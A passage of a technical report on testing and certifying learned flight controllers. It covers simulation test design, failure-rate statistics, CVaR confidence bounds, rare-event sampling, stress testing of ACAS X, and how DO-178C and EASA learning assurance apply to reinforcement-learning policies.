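
None of these experiments compares CVaR, the Wang transform and a standard-deviation penalty on the same aircraft. A designer choosing among them for a flight controller can still compare only their mathematical properties.

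## Designing simulation tests that can support a safety claim

The adaptive nano-drone never crashed in its 15 real flights, but at the usual 95% confidence level, its true crash probability could still be as high as 18% per flight. A drone with that crash probability would complete 15 flights without a crash about one time in 20. A stronger claim needs thousands or millions of flights, which only simulation can supply. Results from simulation apply to the real aircraft only as far as the simulated aircraft and conditions match the real ones.

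### The order of work

1. Declare the *operational design domain*, which is the range of conditions in which the controller should work, such as airspeed, altitude, mass, wind and known faults.
2. Choose a simulator that can produce every hazard in that domain, and compare it with flight data.
3. Define failure in numbers.
4. Freeze the policy.
5. Draw the conditions of each flight at random, with the probabilities expected in service.
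6. Report every flight, every failure and an upper confidence limit on the failure rate.

Designers have to define failure before they see the results, because afterwards they can always find a limit that the policy met. It also helps if the failure is easy to count. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual choice in its field, the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simulator can then treat each aircraft as a point. These events are also more frequent than real collisions, which make up fewer than one in ten of them. Tests of a flight controller could use a similar proxy, such as exceeding an angle of attack a few degrees below the stall.

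Freezing the policy matters because test hours count only for the version of the software that was tested. Littlewood and Wright describe operational testing in which safety-critical software has to complete a set number of realistic test cases without failing. After a failure, the developers remove the fault and test again, and Littlewood and Wright study how long the new test should be. For a neural network, the safest choice is to restart the count of test hours from zero, since retraining can change its commands in any situation, not just the one where it failed.

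A policy chosen for its test results needs a new series of test flights, because it may have done well by chance. Suppose a designer trains 20 policies that each fail on average once in 1,000 flights, and flies each one 3,000 times in simulation. Each policy has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 shows none.

Simulating realistic conditions takes data. For ACAS X, the newest collision avoidance system for airliners and drones, modellers used nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. Katz and colleagues stress that a model built from such data has to keep the links between variables. Aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, for example, so drawing altitude and speed separately would produce encounters that rarely happen. Tests of a flight controller likewise have to keep the links between airspeed,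 mass and gusts. A new type of aircraft has no such records, so modellers have to rely on expert judgement. EASA made the representativeness of data one of three topics in its research project on approving machine learning, which used drone collision avoidance as a test case and published its final report in May 2024.

### What the simulators model and omit

Five simulators show the range of choices. The entries describe their usual configurations, and users can extend most of them.

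| Simulator | Stall | Actuators | Sensors and delay | Turbulence | Structural loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft's Citation model | Reliable only where flight data support it | Lag and fixed limits | Ideal in the 2023 study, measured noise in the 2025 tests | One gust in the 2025 tests | No load limit in the published tests |
| JSBSim | Only if the aircraft's data tables include it | Lag, rate and travel limits, if configured | Noise, lag and delay, if configured | Standard random models | Rigid airframe, accelerations available |
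| X-Plane | Calculated from aerofoil data | Travel and speed set for each aircraft | Mostly ideal | Adjustable wind and turbulence | Load factor available |
| gym-pybullet-drones | No rotor stall | Speed limits, but instant motor response | Ideal | None | None |
| safe-control-gym | No rotor stall | Command limits | Noise can be added | Simple disturbance forces | None |

JSBSim is an open-source program that looks up aerodynamic forces in tables, so its accuracy depends on how well the tables were made. X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, calculates the forces on many small sections of each wing and propeller. It also draws realistic scenery, which makes it useful for testing cameras. gym-pybullet-drones, a drone simulator from robotics research, has optional models of drag, ground effect and the downwash from other drones. Another, safe-control-gym, adds explicit safety constraints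 and random changes in mass and inertia.

Among newer drone simulators, RotorPy includes motor lag, wind and more detailed rotor aerodynamics. Aerial Gym and Crazyflow simulate thousands of drones in parallel on a graphics processor. That speed makes large tests practical but doesn't improve the accuracy of the physics.

None of these simulators is a good default for every controller. An inner-loop controller that has to avoid stalls needs a validated aircraft model, or JSBSim with aerodynamic tables checked against stall tests. A drone that flies slowly among obstacles may need a better model of its range sensors more than a better aerodynamic model.

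Testers can easily check whether a simulator can produce each hazard by trying to cause it on purpose. For example, they can hold the elevator fully up and see whether the lift collapses, or command a step that the actuator is too slow to follow. If the simulator can't produce a failure even when someone tries to cause it, a million simulated flights without that failure are no evidence that the aircraft will avoid it.

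### Counting hours without a failure

If failures happen independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of flying n hours without one is e^(−λn). That probability falls to 5% when λ = 3.0/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after n failure-free hours. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

| Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% | Failure-free hours for 99% |
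|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Katz and colleagues estimate that jets worldwide fly more than 75 million hours a year, so 3 billion hours is about 40 years of jet traffic. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* concludes that no statistical method avoids the need for this much testing. They found that even models that predict reliability from the improvement seen during debugging require too much testing.

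A simulator running 8,192 drones in parallel, each at 100 times real time, could complete 3 billion hours in about five months. But it would have to accurately model events that happen once in a billion hours, and nobody has the flight data to check that. The 30,000 hours for a target of 10⁻⁴ per hour are much more useful, because events that happen once in 10,000 hours appear in the records of a large fleet, which can be used to check the simulator.

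A single failure during the test raises the 95% limit from 3.0/n to 4.7/n. Even a controller that exactly meets the safety target has only a 5% chance of finishing the test without a failure, and one ten times safer has a 74% chance. A designer should therefore plan for more hours than the minimum and decide beforehand how many failures to allow.

The choice of formula also affects how many flights are needed. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) suggests Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages, for tests without failures. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000 takes 1.8 million flights with that formula, but about 3,000 with the exact calculation.

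All this assumes independent flights. A thousand flights through the same ten recorded gusts are closer to ten tests than to a thousand.

### A confidence interval for CVaR

With 1,000 flights and α = 0.05, the CVaR estimate is the average loss of the worst 50. Suppose that on the pitch task this average is 200 points, the standard deviation among the 50 losses is 60, and the smallest of them, which estimates the VaR, is 150.

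The obvious standard error is 60/√50 = 8.5, which gives a 95% interval from 183 to 217. This is too narrow. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) explains that it treats the VaR as known, although the VaR is itself an estimate. With s for the standard deviation in the tail, the full large-sample formula is

standard error = √( [ s² + (1 − α) · (CVaR − VaR)² ] / (αn) )

This gives 10.9 points and an interval from 179 to 221. If the requirement were a CVaR of at most 210, the estimate would meet it, but the upper end of the interval would exceed the limit.

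*Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) proves that the estimate is approximately normally distributed in large samples, which justifies this kind of interval. With 50 tail flights, the approximation can fail badly. Suppose the policy also has a fault that loses the full 3,000 points once in 1,000 flights on average. The true CVaR would then be about 257, but the fault would not occur in 37% of 1,000-flight tests, and those tests would give an interval of roughly 179 to 221.

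Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, give an upper limit that allows for such faults. It assumes only independent flights and a known worst possible loss b:

upper limit = (ε/α) · b + (1 − ε/α) · (average loss of the worst fraction α − ε)

where ε = √( ln(1/0.05) / 2n ) for 95% confidence. With 1,000 flights ε is 0.039, so 77% of the weight falls on b. If the worst 11 flights average 300 points, the upper limit is about 2,390. Even 240,000 flights would leave 5% of the weight on b, which adds 150 points.

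The interval up to 221 assumes that the test flights include a fair sample of everything that can go wrong, while the limit of 2,390 assumes that almost anything might be missing. Extreme value theory makes an assumption between these two. It fits a standard curve to the largest observed losses and assumes that the missing losses follow the same curve. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) derives confidence intervals this way and reports large improvements for heavy-tailed losses, where extreme values are relatively common. But the method fails if the missing losses don't follow that curve. For example, large tracking errors in gusts are little help in estimating how often an aircraft stalls.

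A designer can mostly avoid this problem by treating crashes separately, using the number of failure-free hours to estimate an upper bound on the crash rate and CVaR to describe the losses on flights that didn't crash.

### Importance sampling

When failures are rare, a tester can sample dangerous conditions more often and correct for it with the same kind of weights that Greenberg and colleagues use in training. With N test flights, and with p(x) and q(x) for the probability of conditions x in service and in the test, the estimate is

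P(failure) ≈ (1/N) · sum of p(x)/q(x) over the flights that failed

This is right on average, provided that q is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, estimated the failure probability of a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The flight simulator X-Plane generated the images. The tests varied the glide slope angle, normally distributed around 3°, and the distance to the runway, up to 4 nautical miles. A test counted as a failure if the network missed the runway in the image.

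Their algorithm fits a statistical model that predicts where the network will fail. In each round it tests three new points: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside the predicted failure region. After 333 rounds, or 999 images, it had found 571 failures. Weighting each failure by how likely its conditions are on a real approach gave a failure probability of 0.58%. Plain sampling would have found about six failures in 999 images, which would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.3%.

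The method came within 1% of the true probability on three artificial problems with known answers, but the true value for the runway detector is unknown. The final figure comes from evaluating the statistical model on a grid of 250,000 points, so it would omit a small failure region that the 999 images missed. Moss and colleagues emphasise that the result depends heavily on the assumed distributions of angle and distance. The result is also a probability per image, so an engineer would have to know how many missed detections in a row the landing system can tolerate to convert it into a rate per flight hour.

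This case was favourable because it had only two variables. It is much better to change a few quantities that apply to the whole flight, such as the overall gust strength and the centre of gravity, than to make the gusts slightly stronger at every time step. A 30-second flight of the Citation has 3,000 time steps. If the gusts are independent and normally distributed, raising their standard deviation by just 10% at each step makes the weights so uneven that about 10²⁰ flights would carry as much information as one ordinary flight.

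A poor choice of q can also give a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose half of the failure probability comes from a combination of icing and a rearward centre of gravity that q almost never produces. Most tests would then give an estimate of about half the true probability, with a narrow confidence interval.

### Reaching very small probabilities in steps

*Multilevel splitting* divides a rare failure into a chain of more likely events. For a stall, the levels could be successively smaller margins between the angle of attack and its limit. The tester keeps the 10% of flights with the smallest margins, copies them with slightly changed disturbances, and again keeps the worst 10%. Nine rounds give an estimated probability of 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, from perhaps tens of thousands of simulations.

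The method needs a measure that shows when a flight is getting closer to failure. It suits a stall that follows a gradual loss of speed, but not a software error that suddenly commands full elevator, because the earlier levels of the measure would give no warning of the error.

The 2020 survey also describes an approach particularly suited to learned controllers, which uses earlier versions of the policy saved during training. These versions fail more often than the finished policy but in related ways, so testers can use their failures to learn which conditions are dangerous and then concentrate tests of the finished policy on those conditions.

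### Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X

In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), a reinforcement learner controls the disturbances and learns to make the system fail. It receives a bonus for a near mid-air collision or, if none occurs, a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft. At every step it also receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the learner searches for the most likely way for the system to fail.

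The system under test was a prototype of ACAS X, supplied as a finished program whose internal state the learner had no access to. The learner therefore chose only the random seeds, and replayed a sequence of seeds to return to an earlier situation. This makes the technique easy to apply to a frozen policy in almost any simulator.

The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Plain random sampling found none in the same computing time. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the advised climb started from below the other aircraft. In others, three aircraft received conflicting messages from one another, and none gained vertical separation. The developers already knew about the conflicting messages and were working on the problem.

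The encounters started in positions likely to lead to a near collision, and an adversary then chose the pilots' manoeuvres, so the 18% is not a failure rate. The other 82 searches don't show that those encounters were safe, because the learner may have missed a failure. The probability claims for ACAS X come from plain simulation of far more encounters. In a set of 75 million, the near-collision probability was 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, compared with 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ for TCAS, the older system that ACAS X replaces. Converting these figures to rates per flight hour requires knowing how often such encounters occur.

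The same study ran both systems side by side to find encounters that only one of them handled. It searched from 2,700 starting situations and found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X had a near collision and 39 in which only TCAS did. A designer could compare a risk-averse policy with its risk-neutral version in the same way, to see which failures the added caution prevents and which new ones it causes.

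| Method | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | An upper limit on the failure rate in the simulator | A limit below about 3/n |
| Importance sampling | A lower failure rate from fewer flights | Failures in conditions it rarely samples |
| Multilevel splitting | Very small probabilities | Sudden failures without a shrinking margin |
| Adaptive stress testing | The existence of a failure and a likely path to it | Any failure rate, or the absence of failures |
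| Hand-picked worst cases | Behaviour in those cases | Any failure rate |

### From the simulator to the aircraft

Every probability in that table applies to the simulator and may differ in real flight. The stress tests of ACAS X, for instance, assumed noise-free sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. Real pilots sometimes respond late or not at all, which would add failures. The simulator also left out the early warnings that make pilots less likely to manoeuvre suddenly towards another aircraft, and including them would remove some failures.

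Domain randomisation, which varies the simulated aircraft from one training flight to the next, makes it more likely that the real aircraft falls within the range the policy has practised. But it covers only errors in quantities the simulator already models. For example, varying the lift coefficient by 20% doesn't prepare the policy for a stall if the simulated wing never stalls. The final test should draw its conditions from the distribution expected in service, because training ranges are often deliberately wider.

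*Hardware-in-the-loop* testing connects the real flight computer, and sometimes real actuators, to a simulated aircraft. It exposes delays, rounding errors and lost messages that a desktop simulation leaves out. If the computer takes 30 milliseconds longer than expected while the nose is rising at 20° per second, the nose rises another 0.6° before the elevator responds. A policy trained without simulated delay may then make the aircraft oscillate. The real computer has to run in real time, so one test rig would need almost three and a half years to complete 30,000 hours. The purpose of these tests is to check that the faster simulation represents the hardware correctly, which may take only a few hundred well-chosen hours.

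Flight tests do the same for the aerodynamics. Moss and colleagues propose selecting simulated cases that are safe to fly, flying them, and comparing the results with the simulation. The ACAS X team flew the airliner version through 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct its simulation tools. Katz and colleagues note that such flights aren't intended to show that a system meets its safety requirement.

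Comparing average flights is not enough when the claim concerns CVaR. Pariente and Indelman's formula also covers simulator error if ε is the most by which the simulator understates the probability of exceeding any given loss. For the 1,000 flights above, an error of one percentage point would put 20% of the weight on the worst possible loss. The upper limit on the real CVaR would then be about 770 points, even if the simulated CVaR of 200 were exact. With α = 0.05, an error of five percentage points or more would make the limit equal to the worst possible loss.

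Showing that the error is this small takes many real flights. By the same statistics, 279 randomly chosen flights could show only that the two distributions agree to within about seven percentage points. Showing agreement to within one point would take about 15,000 flights, even if the simulator were perfect.

Errors in the tail can also reverse a comparison between policies. Suppose a simulator does not model stall. In it, policy A, which flies at high angles of attack, has a CVaR of 150, and the gentler policy B has 170. If A stalls on 1% of real flights and each stall adds 400 points to a flight already in the worst 5%, A's real CVaR is 230, and a designer who chose A for its lower simulated CVaR has chosen the worse policy. Training makes this more likely because it reinforces any behaviour that scores well in the simulator, including manoeuvres that do so only because the simulator is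 wrong.

For the strictest targets, doubt about the simulator matters more than the test results. Suppose the target is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and the system meets it in simulation, but engineers see a 1% chance that the simulator lacks a hazard that would cause 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. The expected rate is then about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the target, and further simulated flights won't reduce it. Engineers can find what a simulator lacks by operating the system in service. After years of simulation and two series of flight tests, ACAS X flew across the United States for nine months in an operational evaluation, and its developers still had to change the alerting logic and the software that tracks other aircraft.

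## Checking a learned controller against airworthiness requirements

Demonstrating the strictest safety targets through testing would take billions of realistic test hours, more than anyone can complete, so aviation authorities also examine how developers built the software. They expect to trace each hazard to written requirements, the requirements to code, and the code to tests. A trained network's learned parameters cannot be traced to individual requirements, and risk-sensitive training does not change this.

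### Standards and assurance levels

The FAA distinguishes failures from errors. A failure occurs when a part stops working as intended, and engineers can often estimate its rate from service records. Errors include mistakes in the requirements, design or implementation, and they can cause failures. Developers of simple systems can find errors by testing exhaustively. Complex systems have too many states for that, so their developers use *development assurance*, a planned set of activities for finding and correcting errors that is more rigorous where the consequences are worse. A learned controller that stalls an aircraft while every part is working has an error in this sense.

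Four industry standards divide up the work:

- ARP4754B, or SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), covers the aircraft and its systems, including checks that the requirements are right and that the design meets them.
- ARP4761A, or SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), covers the safety assessment, which identifies failure conditions and classifies their severity.
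- DO-178C covers software.
- DO-254, published by the standards body RTCA, covers electronic hardware.

Applicants are not legally required to use these standards. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way to comply, but an applicant who chooses it should meet every objective for the software's level. For aircraft and systems, the FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) recognises the previous edition, ARP4754A.

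The assurance level runs from A, the strictest, to D. It depends on the worst failure condition the software could contribute to and, for small aeroplanes, also on the type of aircraft. The table lists the typical levels for a primary system and the allowed probability of each failure condition per flight hour. The last column comes from 2011 FAA guidance and applies to aeroplanes of up to about 2.7 tonnes, typically with a single piston engine.

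| Worst failure condition | Large aeroplane | Light aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A (10⁻⁹) | C (10⁻⁶) |
| Hazardous | B (10⁻⁷) | C (10⁻⁵) |
| Major | C (10⁻⁵) | C (10⁻⁴) |
| Minor | D (10⁻³) | D (10⁻³) |

The 10⁻⁶ figure comes from accident records. Light single-engine aeroplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility, and roughly a tenth of those were due to the aeroplane's systems. The FAA divided the resulting 10⁻⁵ per hour among ten assumed failure conditions. The same learned controller could therefore need level A on an airliner and only level C on a light aeroplane.

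### One requirement for a pitch controller

The controller's level also depends on how much authority it has over the aircraft. The FAA's examples for light aeroplanes classify an autopilot malfunction without warning as major if the autopilot has limited authority over one axis, hazardous if it has limited authority over several, and catastrophic if its authority is unlimited. The pitch policy from the background section can command the full elevator range, so its malfunction would probably count as catastrophic. If the policy could adjust a conventional controller's command by only a degree or two, a designer could argue that its malfunction should be classified as major. Limiting authority in this way may be the simplest way to make approval easier, but it also rules out most of what a learned controller might do in an emergency.

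Suppose the controller has full authority on a large aeroplane, and that engineers have set a maximum angle of attack of 12°. (The angles here are invented.) With conventional software, the chain would look like this:

1. **Hazard.** The controller raises the nose until the wing stalls, without warning the pilots. This is catastrophic, so the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour and the software needs level A.
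2. **System requirement.** The pitch controller shall not raise the angle of attack above 12°.
3. **High-level software requirement.** The software shall reduce nose-up commands as the angle of attack rises from 10° to 12°, and shall give none above 12°.
4. **Low-level requirement.** Every 10 milliseconds, the software shall multiply any nose-up command by (12 − angle of attack)/2, limited to the range from 0 to 1.
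5. **Code.** A few lines carry out this calculation.
6. **Tests.** For a nose-up command of 8°, the output must be 8° at an angle of attack of 9°, 4° at 11° and zero at 13°. Further tests simulate a failed sensor.

Engineers check that every requirement has code and a test, and that all the code traces back to a requirement. They also measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that the tests have run. If some lines never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains code it shouldn't. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

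None of this proves that the requirement is good enough. A gust could push the angle of attack past 12° even with no nose-up elevator, so engineers still have to check the rule against the aircraft's behaviour in simulation and flight. But an assessor who doubts the design can find the line containing the 12° figure and dispute it.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

The trained policy has three inputs and two layers of 64 neurons, and it outputs one elevator command. If it replaces the code, the hazard and the system requirement stay the same. Engineers can still write the high-level requirement, which describes what the network should do, but nobody writes the low-level requirement, because training determines how the network calculates its command.

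*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes this as the loss of the usual "shall" statements. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) suggests that the data take the place of the low-level requirements for networks trained on examples. It adds that a gap remains between what the requirements specify and what the network does.

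The next link, from requirements to code, fails because the policy consists of 4,481 weights and offsets. Most of them affect the elevator command over a large part of the flight envelope, so no engineer can point to the ones that implement the 12° limit. The upward check, from code to requirements, also fails because reviewers normally find unintended functions by looking for code without a requirement, and no individual weight has a requirement.

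Luettig and colleagues found a partial solution in a case study called ADIMA, in which small networks identify the lamps connected to an aircraft computer. They kept the general arithmetic as ordinary code under DO-178C and stored the weights as *parameter data*, an existing category for values that configure a program. This makes the arithmetic traceable, but engineers can't check each weight against a requirement, as they normally can with configuration values.

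Structural coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. The program multiplies, adds and applies the same function at each neuron, whatever the aircraft is doing. If that function is the common ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, one test will almost certainly run both of its branches somewhere among the 128 neurons. Yet the first layer alone can divide the range of possible values for the three inputs into as many as 43,745 regions, each with a different set of active neurons, and one test covers only one of them. Luettig and colleagues report that counting neurons instead of lines of code doesn't cover the behaviour in the same way either.

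ADIMA's classifier made no mistakes on the training and validation data, but it then misidentified every motor and every empty socket, mostly with complete confidence. A second network, trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs, detected these cases. Even for a network this small, Luettig and colleagues could not say how much test data would be enough.

A network's lack of low-level requirements matters less at level D, where assurance may stop at the high-level requirements. From level C upwards, assurance has to cover all levels of requirements.

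### No dataset, and a different policy every time

Reviewers can inspect a labelled dataset for gaps before training starts, but the pitch policy produces its own data as it trains. The states covered depend on how the policy behaves at the time and on the risk setting the designer chooses. The conservative agent in the 2025 Citation study collected less data at extreme angles of attack, which matter most for a stall requirement. Developers can save the training flights for inspection, but most come from earlier versions of the policy that will never fly on an aircraft.

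The simulator replaces the dataset, so its accuracy becomes part of the approval problem. DO-330, the standard for development tools, applies to any tool whose output becomes part of the software and could introduce an error. Luettig and colleagues explain that developers can avoid qualifying such a tool by verifying its output. With an ordinary code generator, they can compare the generated code with the design it came from, but a policy has no such design, so they would have to verify its behaviour directly, which is the problem they started with.

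The reward takes the place of the requirements and can contradict them. On the Citation, the policy that avoided the stall earned a lower return for doing so. Adding a penalty above 12° would help, but training could still produce a policy that trades a violation for better tracking, which the requirement doesn't allow. Assessors would therefore have to review the reward about as carefully as a written requirement, and the conventional standards don't explain how.

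Compiling the same code twice with the same tools should produce the same program, but training twice from different random starting points produces two different controllers. One may be much worse, as the wide spread of the SAC agents' returns in the 2023 Citation study suggests. Fixing the random seed can make a training run repeatable, but a small change to the reward or a software library may still lead to a different policy. Evidence of a good development process therefore gives less assurance than it does for conventional code, and the applicant has to freeze one set of weights and collect evidence about that set.

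Redundancy is also harder to achieve with learned controllers. Aircraft designers protect against software errors by using dissimilar programs, which are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. Luettig and colleagues ask what would make two learned models dissimilar enough. Different random seeds are surely not sufficient for reinforcement learning, since neither policy would learn to avoid stalls if the simulator didn't model them.

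### A tail level with no hazard behind it

A safety assessor who finds α = 0.05 in a training report can't trace it to a hazard. The designer picked it because it gave good results, much as they picked the learning rate. The safety assessment uses severity classes and average probabilities per flight hour, and neither corresponds to the worst 5% of training episodes.

CVaR can't be converted into a failure rate. Suppose one policy loses 300 points on each of its worst 5% of flights and never stalls. Another loses 600 points in a stall on 1% of flights and 225 points on the next worst 4%. Both have a CVaR of 300 points over the worst 5% of flights, but if each flight lasts 30 seconds, the second policy stalls an average of 1.2 times per flight hour.

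The closest precedent is probably automatic landing, where the rules contain statistical limits. Luettig and colleagues cite a European limit of one in a million on the probability of touching down less than 60 metres past the runway threshold. The rules for low-visibility operations also allow a pass-or-fail test with at least 46 successful approaches. However, 46 approaches without a failure establish with 90% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 5%, so evidence for one in a million has to come from elsewhere. Authorities can therefore accept probabilistic requirements, but these rules limit the probability of a specified event, not the average of the worst outcomes.

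The network that estimates risk is usually not on the aircraft. The Citation would carry only the actor, because the critic is needed only for training. A graph of the critic's predicted quantiles may help developers find mistakes, but it describes a different network from the one they want approved. The nano-drone at Delft is an exception because its quantile network chooses the commands and sets the risk level. Both that network and the rule for adjusting α would need approval.

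A low CVaR during training is even weaker evidence, because the algorithm measured it while the policy was still changing, the policy's commands included random exploration, and the training conditions may not match those in service. Testing the frozen policy under realistic conditions removes these objections, but there is still no established way to use the result in the safety assessment. According to Luettig and colleagues, authorities can either continue to treat mistakes in a learned model through requirements and design assurance, or add a failure probability for the model to the fault calculations. How to calculate that probability is still an open research question.

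### Risk-sensitive training as a design choice

An applicant could reply that none of this should count against CVaR training, because a learned control law should be treated like a conventional one. Control engineers often choose feedback gains with an optimisation method whose weights they adjust by trial and error. Nobody asks them to trace those weights to a hazard, and the authorities approve the finished control law.

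Current regulatory thinking partly supports this argument. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, European guidance focuses on the frozen model and requires the training environment to be qualified only when the applicant claims credit for it. They report that the FAA also wants an evaluation of the deployed model more than a description of its development.

The argument is sound, but it means that the applicant can't cite α as evidence of safety. Risk-sensitive training may still produce a better candidate controller, which can help a lot because a safer controller is more likely to complete a long test without a failure.

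The comparison with hand-tuned gains is limited because an engineer can calculate stability margins for a feedback law with three gains, while comparable assurance for 4,481 weights requires formal proofs or a monitor that limits the damage if the network is wrong. Without either, the design-choice argument is plausible at level D and weak at level A.

### Requirements written for reinforcement learning

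Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, propose requirements for the parts of the process that the conventional standards leave out. They sort applications into four levels, A to D, by how severe the worst foreseeable outcome is and how much authority the human user keeps. Each level includes the requirements of those below it, and an applicant in doubt should choose the stricter level.

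Their survey of applications rates attitude control as highly critical but not autonomous. The "not autonomous" rating is hard to reconcile with a policy that moves the elevator 100 times a second, too fast for a pilot to review each command. Level A seems right for the pitch controller. Here are the main level A requirements, compared with the risk-averse Citation controller as published in 2023.

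| Subject | Level A requirement | Citation controller |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Use limited to tested combinations of states and actions | No declared limits on use |
| Environment | Real or high-fidelity training environment, with all disturbances represented and validated | Validated aircraft model, but ideal sensors and no reported turbulence |
| Aircraft | Training with real data from the aircraft, and safeguards if it stops performing as expected | Simulated aircraft, no reported safeguards |
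| Actions | No forbidden actions or temporary "bad" states, with safeguards and contingency plans | Avoided a stall in one published manoeuvre |
| Hazards | Tests over the whole operating range and worst cases, with prediction of future hazards | No systematic tests of gusts or faults |
| Updates | New certification after any change | Every retrained agent would need its own |

The controller was a research demonstration, so its failure here is unsurprising. It would come closer to passing at level C, which requires tests over the expected range of use and a simulator with good similarity to real operations. The 2025 tests with gusts, sensor noise and faults are a step towards meeting level C.

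Some of the requirements are practical for a small policy. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues want applicants to map states to actions and show that no forbidden command occurs. The pitch policy has three inputs, so a grid with 100 values per input has a million points, which take one second to check at a million evaluations per second. The full attitude controller has seven inputs, so its grid would have 10¹⁴ points and take about three years. Measured states will also rarely match a grid point exactly, so the applicant would have to decide how close a state must be to a tested point to count as tested. The proposal doesn't specify a distance.

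The map shows the command but not what the aircraft does next. Because the policy doesn't receive airspeed, the same command can have different results. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore also require an analysis of action sequences, which for an aircraft again depends on the simulator.

The ban on temporary bad states, which starts at level B, is too absolute for flight. If an angle of attack above 12° counts as bad, a strong enough gust will cause a violation whatever the controller does. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe states are difficult to determine, and that forbidding states during training can make the policy worse. A limit on the probability of entering such a state would be more realistic, and an assessor could compare it with the official targets. But the proposal sets no numerical limits, and terms such as "fair representation" and "high level of fidelity" leave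 the decision to the assessor.

The requirements don't mention risk measures or tail levels either. The application would list α as a training setting, and Ribeiro and colleagues class a change to those settings as a core modification. At level A, retraining with α = 0.1 instead of 0.05 would therefore require a new certification. This is strict but reasonable, because retraining can change every weight. Level B allows separate approval of extra training for new situations if the applicant shows that existing behaviour is unaffected. This would be difficult to show for a neural network, because training on steep climbs can alter the weights used in level flight.

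The proposal's main strength is that it makes the simulator and the simulated aircraft subject to approval in their own right. It also lists the critic and the stored training data among the files that an applicant may have to supply, so assessors could at least see which states the policy was trained in. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the framework as a starting point and plan to try it on applications in the final stage of development.

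## Applying for approval in Europe and the United States

Neither EASA nor the FAA has finished rules for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, so applicants must agree with the authority on what evidence is enough for each project. EASA is writing a general framework for AI and extended it to reinforcement learning in a draft of June 2026. The FAA works from individual applications and has approved a method for one advisory function whose failure would have only minor effects. Small drones have separate routes to approval, in which the number of people below the flight path can matter as much as the controller.

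### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's learning assurance adapts development assurance to trained models. The agency's *MLEAP Final Report* describes objectives for each development step, for both the AI part and the system around it. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentary on EASA's June draft, explains that the applicant no longer has to trace each output to a requirement. Instead, the operational design domain serves as a "proxy", and the applicant shows that the model produced its output within the conditions it was built to handle.

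A network's design domain is weaker evidence than a trace from a requirement to a line of code. It shows only that the aircraft was flying within a certain range, for example between 60 and 120 metres per second, when the network chose its command.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements on the way down and verification on the way up. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean added a second V for learning, which makes a W. The first column of the table below lists their steps in order, and the last shows how they apply to the pitch policy.

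| Step | What the applicant does | For the pitch policy |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | Writes requirements for the learned part | Keep the angle of attack below 12° at stated speeds and altitudes |
| Data management | Collects data and checks that they are complete and representative | Choose starting states, gusts and faults, and validate the simulator |
| Learning process management | Chooses the model, the algorithm and the measures of success | Fix the network size, reward, discount factor and tail level α |
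| Model training | Trains the model | Run the episodes |
| Learning process verification | Tests the model on data it has not seen | Fly the frozen policy in new random conditions |
| Model implementation | Converts the model for the aircraft's computer | Convert 4,481 parameters, perhaps to lower precision |
| Inference model verification and integration | Checks that conversion preserved the behaviour | Compare elevator commands before and after |
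| Independent data and learning verification | Has the data and the training checked independently | Have a second team review simulator, reward and tests |
| Requirements verification | Tests the learned part, then the system | Test the 12° limit on the real computer and in flight |

In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, EASA's Guillaume Soudain calls the independent check a "final gate" before traditional verification. The process fits reinforcement learning imperfectly, because nobody can approve the data before training starts. It records α as a setting of the learning process but does not link it to a hazard.

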